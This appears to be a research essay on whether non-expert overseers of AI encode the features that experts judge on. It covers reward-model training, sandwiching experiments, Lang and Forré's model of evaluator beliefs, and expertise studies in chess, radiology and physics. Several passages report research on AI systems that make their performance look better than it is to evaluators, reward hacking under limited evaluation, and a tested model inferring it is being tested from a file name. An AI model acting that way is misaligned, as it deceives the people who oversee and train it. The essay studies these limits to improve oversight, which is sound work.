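# Do Non-Expert Overseers Perceive the Features That Experts Judge On?

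## The question and why it matters for supervising AI

People who supervise AI systems often know less about the work than specialists do. They compare or rate a system's answers, and AI developers use their judgments to shape how the system behaves. Sometimes a supervisor approves an answer that a specialist would reject. The supervisor may have noticed the same things a specialist would but weighed them differently, or may have missed something. Psychologists who study expertise have debated versions of these two explanations for decades, and the question now bears on the limits of human supervision of AI.

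Suppose an AI system writes a patch (a proposed code change) for a program that keeps account balances. The patch reads a customer's balance, adds a deposit and saves the new total. It is short, has clear comments and passes its tests. A non-programmer reads it and approves it. A programmer rejects it because two copies of the program running at the same time can write to the same record. If the balance is 100 and one copy adds 20 while the other adds 30, both can read 100 before either saves, and the account ends up at 120 or 130 instead of 150.

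The non-programmer may have seen that the two processes could collide and thought it too rare to worry about, or may have read the same lines without noticing that a collision was possible. Nobody can tell which from the approval alone, but the two mistakes need different fixes. If the non-programmer underrated the flaw, they only need to hear how much money it could lose. But if they never noticed it, they can agree completely with that warning and still approve the next bad patch, because they can't tell which patches have the problem.

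An *overseer* is a person who judges an AI system's output in order to train, correct or accept it. An *expert* can judge outputs of a given kind reliably without help, and a *non-expert* can't. A *feature* is a property of an output that a judgment of its quality can depend on, such as whether the comments are clear or whether two processes can collide. An overseer *encodes* a feature by registering it, so that they can use it in their judgment. Looking at the relevant line is not enough. The *weight* of an encoded feature is how much it affects the judgment. In these terms, the non-programmer either encoded the collision and gave it a low weight, or didn't encode it.

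Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, build a similar separation into a mathematical model of human feedback. They distinguish how far a feature is present, how far the evaluator believes it is present, and how much the evaluator values it. In one of their examples, an evaluator may have every line of an attempted mathematical proof and value correctness highly, but lack the competence to tell whether the proof is correct.

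A recent experiment comes fairly close to the patch case, although everyone in it could write at least simple code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. On some tasks the agent's code had a "silent defect", a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. Self-described beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the direction is what one would expect.

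When people handed off code with a silent defect, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. This suggests that they hadn't noticed the defect, rather than that they noticed and ignored it, since noticing a broken requirement should have made them less confident. But missing knowledge can't explain all the misses. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The catch rate also rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions fared, and they presumably didn't learn much Python in between. They could probably have found some of the defects they missed at first if they had looked for them. Other participants saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

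### How judgments become a training signal

When developers use an overseer's judgments for training, a mistake about one patch affects more than that patch. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's outputs. Developers use these judgments to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score outputs, and then use its scores to train the original model. The reward model can score far more outputs than people could read, but its only information about human preferences comes from those judgments.

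Suppose overseers compare two versions of the balance patch. One has a lock, a few extra lines that make the second process wait until the first has finished. An overseer who encodes the collision will prefer the version with the lock, but one who doesn't will see two patches that appear to do the same job and may well choose the shorter one. If most overseers don't encode the collision, the reward model gets some evidence that extra lines are bad and none that locks are good, so training won't penalize the flaw and may discourage the fix.

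Lang and Forré recount a similar case from an early experiment, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching videos of its attempts sometimes believed that the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and they gave positive feedback for the wrong behavior. They presumably knew what mattered, but they encoded the relevant feature with the wrong value, so stressing the importance of grasping further would not have helped.

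Training may also make overseers' blind spots matter more over time. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training AI systems that do safety research on human approval pushes them to remove the errors reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. A human colleague's errors face less of this pressure. This is a prediction about the effect of training, not a measurement of how often it occurs, but the mechanism is simple and doesn't require the system to deceive anyone on purpose.

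An overseer who can't see a feature can still sometimes reward it by accident, through a *proxy feature*, which is a visible feature that happens to occur alongside the unseen one. For example, if patches with locks also tend to have more thorough tests, an overseer who likes thorough tests would favor patches with locks without knowing what a lock is. But training can break this correlation, since a model can earn the reward for thorough tests without adding the lock.

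### Why experts can't simply do the judging

Experts could judge the outputs instead, though some work doesn't require them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues that crowds of non-specialists can label simple images adequately but can't reliably judge an analysis of a geopolitical crisis or the clinical soundness of health advice. Experts help with these harder judgments, but they have limits too.

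One limit is that expertise is narrow. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the observation that experts specialize more as tasks get harder. A heart specialist who reviews a treatment plan for a patient with heart and kidney disease is an expert on part of the plan but may not be on the rest. Finding the right expert is another problem. The forum post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who says that people who aren't good programmers can't tell who the good ones are.

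AI systems can also make mistakes unlike the ones experts have learned to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test for scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues a goal, and puts the word "scheming" in the name of the test file. The model under test could infer from the name that it is being tested. Any reviewer can read the file name, but they also have to realize that the model can read it. A reviewer who has only checked human work has had little reason to practice this.

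Several groups have recently treated human supervision as a bottleneck in its own right. The most direct statement is *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out that human judgments enter at every stage of the process meant to make AI systems behave as people want, from curating data to auditing finished systems. They name five bottlenecks in that supervision: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and "expertise-limited verification". The patch case is an example of the last one. The term fits both explanations, because a non-programmer who can't verify a patch might not perceive the right features or might weight them wrongly.

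Some of the same researchers proposed a workshop for the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting. In the proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback signals measure and list known distortions in human judgment. These distortions work in different ways. Irrelevant alternatives can shift a person's preference between options that the person has examined, while people who settle for the first acceptable option stop searching and may never reach the feature that would have changed their minds.

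Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that companies tell users to check AI output without giving them the means to do it well, and that long use of automated systems weakens the skills that checking requires. If they are right, today's expert overseers could gradually become non-experts.

### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching experiment

*Scalable oversight* means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Most methods try to turn a hard judgment into easier ones. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. Another AI model might assist these judges, or two models might argue opposite sides while the judges decide between them.

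These methods are hard to test because if nobody can judge the output, nobody can check whether the method worked. Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this, called "sandwiching", in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable group. In one of Cotra's examples, expert software engineers first train a model to write short functions, and then people who can't code try to match that result by some other process. In another, people who speak only English or only French, perhaps with a dictionary, try to train a translation model as well as bilingual people did.

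Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into a more detailed experimental design with three parties:

- The non-expert participants understand what the task is and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge that they would need to do it or to supervise it unaided.
- The model has most of the skill or knowledge that the task requires, but it does not reliably use it as people would want.
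- The expert evaluators can judge the model's performance reliably, and they serve as the reference for everyone else.

In this version, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well. They must do this without any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. The experts review the result only at the end of each cycle. If it falls short, the researchers change the oversight method and run the cycle again. They hope to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that people can use it where no expert is available to check.

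Non-experts stop when they are convinced, which becomes a problem when there are features they don't see. A group that can't encode a flaw has no reason to keep going. The confident misses that Dissanayake and colleagues recorded suggest that people may stop too early without sensing that anything is wrong. Overseers also often start from an answer that is usually right, which probably makes this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats that starting point as a difficulty for oversight in itself.

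Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, apply the same three roles to people who have AI write software from a plain-language description. They describe a "verification gap", in which the finished product is often too complex for the user to check, and attribute it to limited time and effort as well as limited expertise. Their method therefore asks the user small questions before the model builds anything, and the user can answer that they don't understand a question. But a user can only give that answer about a feature that someone has raised, and the non-programmer with the balance patch would not have known there was a question to ask.

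### Reweighting, and three views of what experts have

Cotra's list of ways to help non-experts includes two different kinds of help. A model that explains technical terms lets the overseer notice something new. Separating overseers' good judgments from their mistakes works with what they have already noticed. This is a form of *reweighting*, which is any correction that changes how much features, answers or raters count without adding new observations of the output.

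People choosing a restaurant from online reviews give some judgments more weight than others. They discount the reviewer who gives everything five stars, trust the friend who shares their taste, and count complaints about the food more than complaints about the music. This can improve their decision a lot without anyone eating another meal there. But if no reviewer has been in the kitchen, readers can learn about its hygiene from the reviews only through something visible from the dining room. AISI raises the possibility of making a similar correction in AI training by giving more weight to the judgments of more confident raters. Whether this helps depends on whether more confident raters are more often right.

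How much reweighting can help therefore depends on how experts differ from non-experts. One view is that experts encode different features, so the programmer judges the patch on properties that are absent from the non-programmer's judgment. Another is that both groups encode much the same features and differ mainly in how they weight them. A third is that non-experts lack some of the features, but someone can show or teach them what to look for.

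If experts and non-experts differ mostly in how they weight the same features, developers could in principle get close to expert judgment cheaply by collecting ordinary people's ratings and correcting them statistically. If experts perceive different features, the correction can only use proxies for the features that non-experts miss. If non-experts can learn those features, developers should focus on the explanation, training or AI assistant that points them out, and much depends on whether a short explanation is enough or learning takes years of practice. The answer may also differ by feature. The same non-programmer might notice that a patch has no tests but give this too little weight, and might see the danger of a collision once somebody draws a diagram but still be unable to spot the next one alone.

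## Unseen, misread and misweighted features: a formal account

When an expert's judgment of an output depends on some feature, an overseer's judgment can depart from it in three ways.

- The feature is *unseen* if the overseer does not encode it. Their impression of the output would be the same whether the feature was there or not.
- The feature is *misread* if the overseer registers it with the wrong value. An overseer might ask whether two processes can collide, mistake an unrelated line for a lock, and conclude that they can't.
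- The feature is *misweighted* if the overseer registers it correctly but lets it count for too much or too little.

Looking at one patch often isn't enough to tell an unseen feature from a misread one. Someone who has never thought about collisions and someone who has wrongly ruled one out will both treat the patch as safe. Over many patches, the overseer's impression stays constant if the feature is unseen, but varies in the wrong places if it is misread.

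### Lacking the concept and failing to detect

An overseer can fail to see a feature because they don't know such a thing exists, or because they know about it but didn't notice it this time. Economists and logicians who study unawareness make a similar distinction. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) defines unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information, and *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) separates being unable to conceive of something from merely not attending to it. Its example of inattention comes from a Sherlock Holmes story in which Inspector Gregory overlooks that a dog did nothing in the night until Holmes mentions it. One remark is enough because Gregory already knows what a quiet dog is, but telling a non-programmer to "check for collisions" would do little if they don't know what could collide with what.

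Experiments on code review offer a way to tell the two apart. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), developers reviewed code with a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability and asked them to look again. Such a warning can prompt a search, but it can't teach reviewers much about a kind of flaw they have never heard of, so those who find the flaw after the warning very probably knew the concept already. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment with this kind of warning in which developers often missed a well-known and easily detected vulnerability, but a significant portion of them could identify it once they knew that one was there.

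In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave the hint before the review instead, in an online experiment with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code under review. If the reviewers had lacked the concepts, a list of what to look for would probably have helped more than a general request to focus on security.

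Failure after a warning is harder to interpret. The reviewer may lack the concept, or may have it but be unable to find an instance in code this long. Showing them the same flaw in a five-line program could help distinguish these cases. If they object to it there, they have the concept, and their difficulty with the longer program is detection.

Radiologists also leave features unseen, even though they have the concept of a tumor. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a study in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules, small lumps in the lung. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In another 25%, they looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to recognize it. In the remaining 45%, they looked longer but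 didn't report it, which the researchers counted as a failure of decision. The first two kinds of error correspond to unseen features. The third could be misreading, as when a radiologist takes a nodule for harmless tissue, or misweighting.

These percentages depend on how researchers sort the errors. According to *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a single cut-off may put some errors in the wrong group because different abnormalities take different lengths of time to recognize. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* gives another split, in which 60–80% of errors are failures to identify an abnormality that was visible in retrospect and 20–40% are misinterpretations. The method may explain part of the gap. If a radiologist looks at a nodule for a full second, dismisses it and leaves it out of the report, an eye-tracking study will count the error as a failure of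 decision, but a colleague who has only the report will probably conclude that the radiologist missed the nodule.

### Four patches

Programmers call the flaw in the balance patch a *race condition*, because the result depends on which process acts first. Suppose three features determine a patch's quality, and each is either present (1) or absent (0). F means the patch is readable, T that it passes its tests, and R that it has a race condition. An expert scores patches as F + 2T − 6R. An overseer who likes readable code and doesn't see race conditions scores them as 3F + T.

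| Patch | F | T | R | Expert (F + 2T − 6R) | Overseer (3F + T) | Overseer, weights corrected (F + 2T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The overseer ranks D above C, preferring a readable patch that fails its tests to an ugly one that passes. The overseer registered both features correctly but misweighted them, so a developer can repair the ranking by changing the weight on readability from 3 to 1 and the weight on passing tests from 1 to 2, without anyone looking at the patches again.

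The overseer also gives A and B the same score, although the expert puts them at opposite ends of the scale. Changing the weights can't separate them, because they have the same F and the same T, and any calculation that uses only F and T gives the same answer for both. Multiplying the two features together, feeding them into a large neural network, or adding a thousand more overseers who register only F and T wouldn't help. Separating A from B requires a new observation of the patches, by a person or a machine.

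The unseen feature can also distort the correction of weights on the features that the overseer does see. The expert's formula gives readability a weight of 1 and tests a weight of 2, but a developer with only the expert's scores would have to estimate those weights. Fitting a weighted sum of F and T to the expert's four scores by least squares gives −0.2 for readability and 0.8 for tests. Readability gets a negative weight because the one patch with a race condition happens to be readable. This distortion would fade with more patches and no connection between readability and race conditions, but A and B would remain tied.

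### Inverted, random and proxy readings

A developer can correct for some misreadings more fully than others. An overseer who has the expert's weights but gets R exactly backwards reports a race condition in A, C and D and none in B. Their scores for the four patches are −3, 3, −4 and −5, which puts the worst patch on top. But a report that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right. If the developer has asked for the report on race conditions separately and knows that it is always wrong, they can reverse the sign of its weight, so that each reported race condition adds 6 points instead of subtracting 6. The scores become 9, 3, 8 and 7. Each is 6 more than the expert's score, so the differences between patches are the same as the expert's.

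An overseer who reports race conditions by flipping a coin is much less useful. The report is unrelated to the patch, so its best weight is zero, which leaves A and B tied again.

Most unreliable readings lie between these two. Suppose that half of all patches have a race condition and that the overseer's report is right 60% of the time. Then 60% of the patches they flag have a race condition, compared with 40% of the rest. The expert's scores for the two groups therefore differ on average by 20% of 6, or 1.2 points, so the report should get a weight of −1.2 instead of −6. Shrinking the weight limits the damage from false reports but can't correct them. Averaging can help, since the majority of 101 such overseers would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. But overseers misled by the same confusing line don't make independent errors, and if each report is no better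 than chance, the majority is still right only half the time.

When the overseer can't read R, a developer may use a proxy feature. Suppose 80% of patches without a race condition contain a comment about simultaneous access, but only 20% of patches with a race condition do. If half of all patches have race conditions, then 20% of the patches with the comment have one, compared with 80% of the patches without it. By the same calculation as before, the comment should get a weight of 60% of 6, or 3.6 points. A developer who picks commented patches from this collection will cut the share with race conditions from 50% to 20%, using only a feature the overseer can see.

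Training can break this link, just as it can break the one between thorough tests and locks. Suppose the developer trains a model on the formula F + 2T + 3.6 × (comment), and adding the lock makes a patch slightly harder to read, so that F drops from 1 to 0.9. A patch with the comment then scores 6.5 with the lock and 6.6 without it. Training therefore favors the patch with the race condition, though the expert would score it at −3 and the safe patch at 2.9. The weight of 3.6 was correct only for the patches the developer started with.

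Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but a machine's objective includes only some of them. If the machine keeps raising its score on that objective and settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still reduce an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources on an included one, and score higher. They give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but measure only the first two. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources away from the other two, so someone who checked early would have seen no problem.

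The result depends on competition for resources. If locks took no effort and did not reduce readability, training would have no reason to remove them or to add them. The result also assumes a machine that pursues only its objective. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow a trained system to follow its developer's aims to some extent even where nobody checks. In their model, if evaluation drives 80% of the system's behavior, an attribute that nobody evaluates keeps only 20% of its proper weight. An attribute that evaluators register keeps that 20% and also gets some weight from the evaluation, even if they undervalue it. They prove that a system with limited effort puts less than the ideal amount into the attributes nobody evaluates. On this account, unseen features lose proportionally more weight than misweighted ones, but they need not fall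 to the minimum.

Testing the reward model on more human judgments won't reveal the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the method, distinguishes how well a reward model fits the preference data from how well it works once training optimizes against it. The two differ in the four-patch example, where a reward model that ties A and B predicts the overseers' judgments perfectly because the overseers tie them too.

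### Modeling what the overseer believes

A developer who knows what an overseer failed to see can sometimes still learn the right lesson from the overseer's feedback. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. They prove that, under certain conditions, ordinary training produces a system that makes its performance look better than it is, sacrifices some real performance to impress the evaluator, or both. If the developer accounts for the evaluator's limited view, the feedback sometimes determines the evaluator's real preferences, up to a constant that makes no difference. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however much feedback the developer collects.

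That earlier model represents a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic that people think this way, and they replace the probabilities with features. Their model has four parts.

1. The *feature set* is a finite list of the properties that the evaluator cares about. For the patches it is F, T and R.
2. The *true feature strengths* record how far each feature is present in each output. For patch B they are 1, 1 and 1.
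3. The *believed feature strengths* record how far the evaluator thinks each feature is present, given what they observed. An overseer who misses the race condition in B believes 1, 1 and 0.
4. The *values* record how much the evaluator likes or dislikes each feature. For an overseer who shares the expert's values they are 1, 2 and −6.

The true score of an output is the sum of its true strengths, each multiplied by the corresponding value. The overseer's feedback is the same sum with the believed strengths in place of the true ones. The true score of B is therefore 1 + 2 − 6 = −3, while the overseer's feedback on it is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3.

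Unseen and misread features both appear in this model as a gap between true and believed strengths. An unseen race condition, for example, has a believed strength of zero. The model leaves out misweighting because Lang and Forré take the evaluator's own values as the target. If an overseer cares three times as much about readability as about tests, the method will recover that preference, and the expert's weights would have to come from another source.

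### What the feedback leaves open

The developer knows the true and believed strengths but not the values, and wants to work out the true scores from the feedback. How well the developer can do this depends on which values are compatible with the feedback and how much the true scores vary among them.

Write *v* for the list of values. Put the true strengths in a table Λ with one row for each output, and the believed strengths in a table E with one row for each observation. Multiplying a table by a list of values means working out the weighted sum for every row, so Λ*v* is the list of true scores and E*v* is the list of feedback scores. Now change the values by some list *u*. The feedback becomes E*v* + E*u*, which equals the old feedback exactly when E*u* is zero in every row. The feedback is blind to such a change, and mathematicians call the set of all changes of this kind the *kernel*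 of E. Each of them moves the true scores by Λ*u*. The ambiguity that remains is therefore the set of all the lists Λ*u* that come from a *u* in the kernel of E:

ambiguity = Λ(ker E)

If the overseer of the four patches never sees R, the rows of E are (1, 1, 0) for A, (1, 1, 0) for B, (0, 1, 0) for C and (1, 0, 0) for D. Let *u* change the values of F, T and R by *a*, *b* and *c*. The row for D requires *a* to be zero and the row for C requires *b* to be zero, but no row restricts *c*. Multiplied by the true strengths, (0, 0, *c*) changes the score of B by *c* and leaves the other scores unchanged. So the feedback determines the scores of A, C and D but puts no limit on the score of B.

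Ordinary training would take the overseer's 3 for B as B's true score and, since A also got 3, treat race conditions as irrelevant. A developer who models the overseer's beliefs draws no conclusion about race conditions from that tie, because the overseer thought both patches were safe.

The ambiguity concerns the true scores, not the values themselves, and a value can be unknown without making any score ambiguous. If no patch ever had a race condition, the developer still couldn't learn how much the overseer dislikes race conditions, but wouldn't need to, because that value would never affect a score. This holds only as long as the AI system keeps producing patches without race conditions.

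Outside knowledge about the values can shrink the ambiguity. Suppose that the overseer always notices deadlocks, which occur when two processes wait for each other forever, and that the developer has good reason to think the overseer dislikes race conditions exactly as much. Any change to the value of race conditions then requires the same change to the value of deadlocks, which would show up in the feedback. In Lang and Forré's notation, V is the set of values that the developer considers possible, and the ambiguity is Λ(ker E ∩ V), which includes only blind changes that also fit the outside knowledge.

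Lang and Forré call a model *complete* when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about any true score. A model is complete whenever every possible output's feature list can be built by adding, subtracting and scaling the feature lists that the evaluator believed the outputs had. The evaluator doesn't have to be right about any particular output. The overseer who reads R backwards can be part of a complete model, as long as the developer knows about the reversal.

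### Learning the weight from short patches

An overseer who loses track of race conditions in long patches may still see them in short ones. Lang and Forré give a similar example, in which an evaluator fails to detect a code vulnerability. Suppose that patches A, B, C and D are long, and add a five-line patch S that is hard to read, passes its tests and has an obvious race condition. Its true strengths are 0, 1 and 1, and the overseer believes the same, so they score it 2 − 6 = −4.

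Patch C is also hard to read and passes its tests, and the overseer gave it 2. The overseer believes that S and C differ only in the race condition, so the race condition must be worth −4 − 2 = −6. The developer can now score B correctly even though the overseer got it wrong. B has the features that the overseer saw in A, plus those they saw in S, minus those they saw in C, so its score is 3 + (−4) − 2 = −3, which is the expert's score.

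The overseer can supply everything the calculation needs except the fact that B has a race condition. Something else has to detect that, perhaps another AI model or a program that runs two copies of the patch many times with slightly different timing. The detector doesn't have to measure how bad a race condition is compared with a failed test, because the overseer has already provided that comparison. But if the detector misses the race condition, B's score goes back to 3, and nothing in the overseer's feedback will show the error.

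Lang and Forré point out that the overseer must at least sometimes believe that each bad feature is present, since otherwise the feedback gives no information about how much they dislike it. The belief doesn't have to be true. An overseer who wrongly thinks a harmless patch has a race condition reveals as much about their values as one who finds a real one, as long as the developer knows what they believed.

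### Where the model assumes too much

The calculation for B relied on adding and subtracting, so it works only if the features contribute to the score independently. Real features often interact. A race condition is much more serious in a program that keeps account balances than in one that counts visitors to a web page. If the short patches come from toy programs, the overseer may reasonably score the flaw at −1, and the developer will then apply that weight to the account-balance program. One could add "race condition in code that handles money" to the list as a separate feature, but then the overseer has to see examples of that feature too.

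Knowing the overseer's beliefs is probably the hardest requirement. Suppose the overseer only half suspects a race condition in S, with a believed strength of 0.5. They will score S at 2 − 3 = −1. A developer who assumes they were sure will infer a value of −3 for race conditions instead of −6, and then score B at 0 instead of −3. Beliefs also change with practice and tiredness, and asking about them can change them too, because an overseer who is asked "did you see a race condition?" knows to look for one. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs precisely, or even list all the features the person uses. They show that a looser model can stand in for the true one if it is complete and can represent every combination of true scores and feedback that the true one allows, and they suggest using large AI models to build it.

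The third assumption matters for overseers who lack the concept. In Lang and Forré's model, the evaluator may be unable to tell how strongly a feature is present, but the feature is already on their list and has a value. Someone who has never heard of race conditions will give S the same score as C, because both are ugly patches that pass their tests. If the developer assumes that this overseer saw the race condition, they will infer that the overseer doesn't mind it. A developer who knows that the overseer didn't see it learns nothing about how the overseer values it, however short the patch is.

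A developer may still be able to use such a person's judgment by choosing a different feature. The non-programmer has no opinion about race conditions but a strong one about money disappearing from accounts, and can express it when shown a balance of 120 that should be 150. The developer could learn the weight of "balances come out wrong" from cases like that. Detection then becomes harder, because the detector has to predict which patches will lose money as well as find the ones in which two processes can collide. This approach works only for flaws whose consequences the overseer can recognize, and it remains open whether "balances come out wrong" is a different feature or the same one under another description.

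## The view that experts encode different features

One view is that experts encode features that non-experts don't. Judgments of quality are poor evidence for this view because they depend on both which features a person encoded and how they weighted them. Psychologists have therefore mostly tested it with tasks that don't involve judging quality. They show people something for a few seconds and ask them to rebuild it from memory, ask them which items belong together, or record their eye movements and brain activity.

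### Five seconds at a chessboard

The best-known results come from chess. According to *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), Adriaan de Groot found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, but masters considered better moves. De Groot then showed players a position for about five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters typically got 23 or 24 of 25 pieces right, and weaker players got far fewer. When the pieces stood on random squares, masters did no better than anyone else, so a generally good memory can't explain their success.

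Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. The table gives the average number of pieces each put on the correct square after one five-second look. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, later estimated the figures for random boards from Chase and Simon's graph.

| Positions | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
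|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a real game (24–26 pieces) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| End of a real game (12–15 pieces) | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Random board (24–26 pieces) | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

The master complained that some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, he placed 81% of the pieces correctly, compared with 49% for the amateur and 33% for the beginner. He recognized four of these nine positions but recalled them only slightly better than the other five (83% versus 79%), so he wasn't just remembering famous games.

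Chase and Simon attributed the master's advantage to *chunks*, groups of pieces that a player stores and recalls as one unit. If a person can hold only about five units in short-term memory, a master who recalls 20 pieces must be holding about four in each. To find where chunks began and ended, they also had the players copy a position that stayed in view, and they treated the pieces placed after a single glance as one chunk. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance, so Chase and Simon took a longer pause in the memory test as the start of a new chunk.

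But a chunk could be just an efficient way to store what a beginner also sees. The positions of 25 pieces are the same however a player groups them. Experts encode different features only if their chunks include properties that no single piece has, such as one piece attacking another.

Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, looked for such properties by comparing 25 rated players with 25 people who couldn't correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. They counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them together on two successive attempts. They then counted the relations between consecutive pieces in each chunk: same color, same type, neighboring squares, attack and defense. Players and non-players averaged nearly the same number of relations per pair of pieces, 2.81 and 2.66. People who don't know the rules can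 still group pieces by color, type and location, as with a row of black pawns. But 63% of the players' chunks contained an attack or defense relation, compared with 36% of the non-players' chunks.

The 36% probably comes from non-players grouping pieces by color and position rather than noticing some of the attacks. Because neighboring pieces of the same color often defend each other, closeness on the board is a proxy feature for defense, and a person who groups pieces this way will pick up some of these relations without knowing that they exist.

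The evidence for different features is weaker among the rated players. Higher-rated players had larger chunks, but their chunks did not contain reliably more attacks and defenses. Gong and colleagues also cite an analysis by Lane and Gobet, who concluded that players of all strengths use "the same perceptual building blocks". So the clearest difference in which features people encode is between those who know how the pieces move and those who don't. Stronger players may mostly encode more of what weaker players encode, although 25 players are too few to rule out a modest difference in the features themselves.

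### What survives scrambling

Stronger chess players recall slightly more pieces than weaker ones even on random boards, although textbooks long reported that their advantage vanishes there. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them. A result this lopsided would occur less than 0.2% of the time if skill made no difference. The exception was Chase and Simon's original study, which had three players. A 400-point rating advantage, enough for the stronger player to expect about 91% of the points in a match, was associated with recalling about one more piece on a random board and five more on a real one.

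In the experiments where Gobet and Simon could check, masters did not place significantly more pieces wrongly than weaker players did, which suggests that masters didn't recall more of a random board just by guessing more often. Gobet and Simon think masters know so many patterns that a few turn up by accident even on a random board. A computer program that had learned patterns from real games also recalled more of a random board the more patterns it had learned.

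The effect also appears outside chess. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found that experts recalled scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. In the studies with enough data, the correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. In six of these studies, programmers saw the lines of a program in random order, and the correlation across those six was 0.36.

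Some of the features experts encode are therefore small and local, and don't depend on understanding the whole. This matters for oversight methods that cut a long output into short pieces for non-experts to judge. A programmer who sees ten lines out of context will probably still notice things that a non-programmer doesn't. But the experts in these experiments lost most of their advantage when the larger structure disappeared, so cutting up the work may hide features from experts too.

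### Sorting physics problems

Five seconds is much less time than an overseer would normally have. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) let people work at their own pace in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*. They gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without pencil and paper, the participants grouped the problems by how they would solve them.

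Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average and nearly reproduced them when they sorted the cards again. But the groups put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on a slope. Six of the eight doctoral students paired problems that had no objects in common but both required the conservation of energy. Of the 20 kinds of pile that more than one person in a group made, only five appeared in both groups.

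The undergraduates weren't short of time. They took about 30 seconds per problem and the experts took 45, so the experts' categories seem to have needed more work. This differs from chess, where a master takes in the board at a glance.

Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems that mixed objects and principles, so that two problems could both involve a spring but need different laws. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted them entirely by appearance. He labeled one pile "conservation of energy" because its two problems mentioned energy, although both were mainly about momentum. A physics professor sorted all but one by the principle the researchers had intended. A fourth-year undergraduate used principles but split the problems about forces by the objects in them. These are single cases, but they suggest that novices move toward the expert's categories gradually.

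In another part of the study, two physicists and two students with top grades in a first course named the features that led them to an approach. The only feature both pairs named was "spring". The students named things in the text, such as friction and gravity, while the physicists named conditions it did not mention, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of outside forces. Chi and colleagues call these conditions *second-order features*, because a reader has to derive them from the words.

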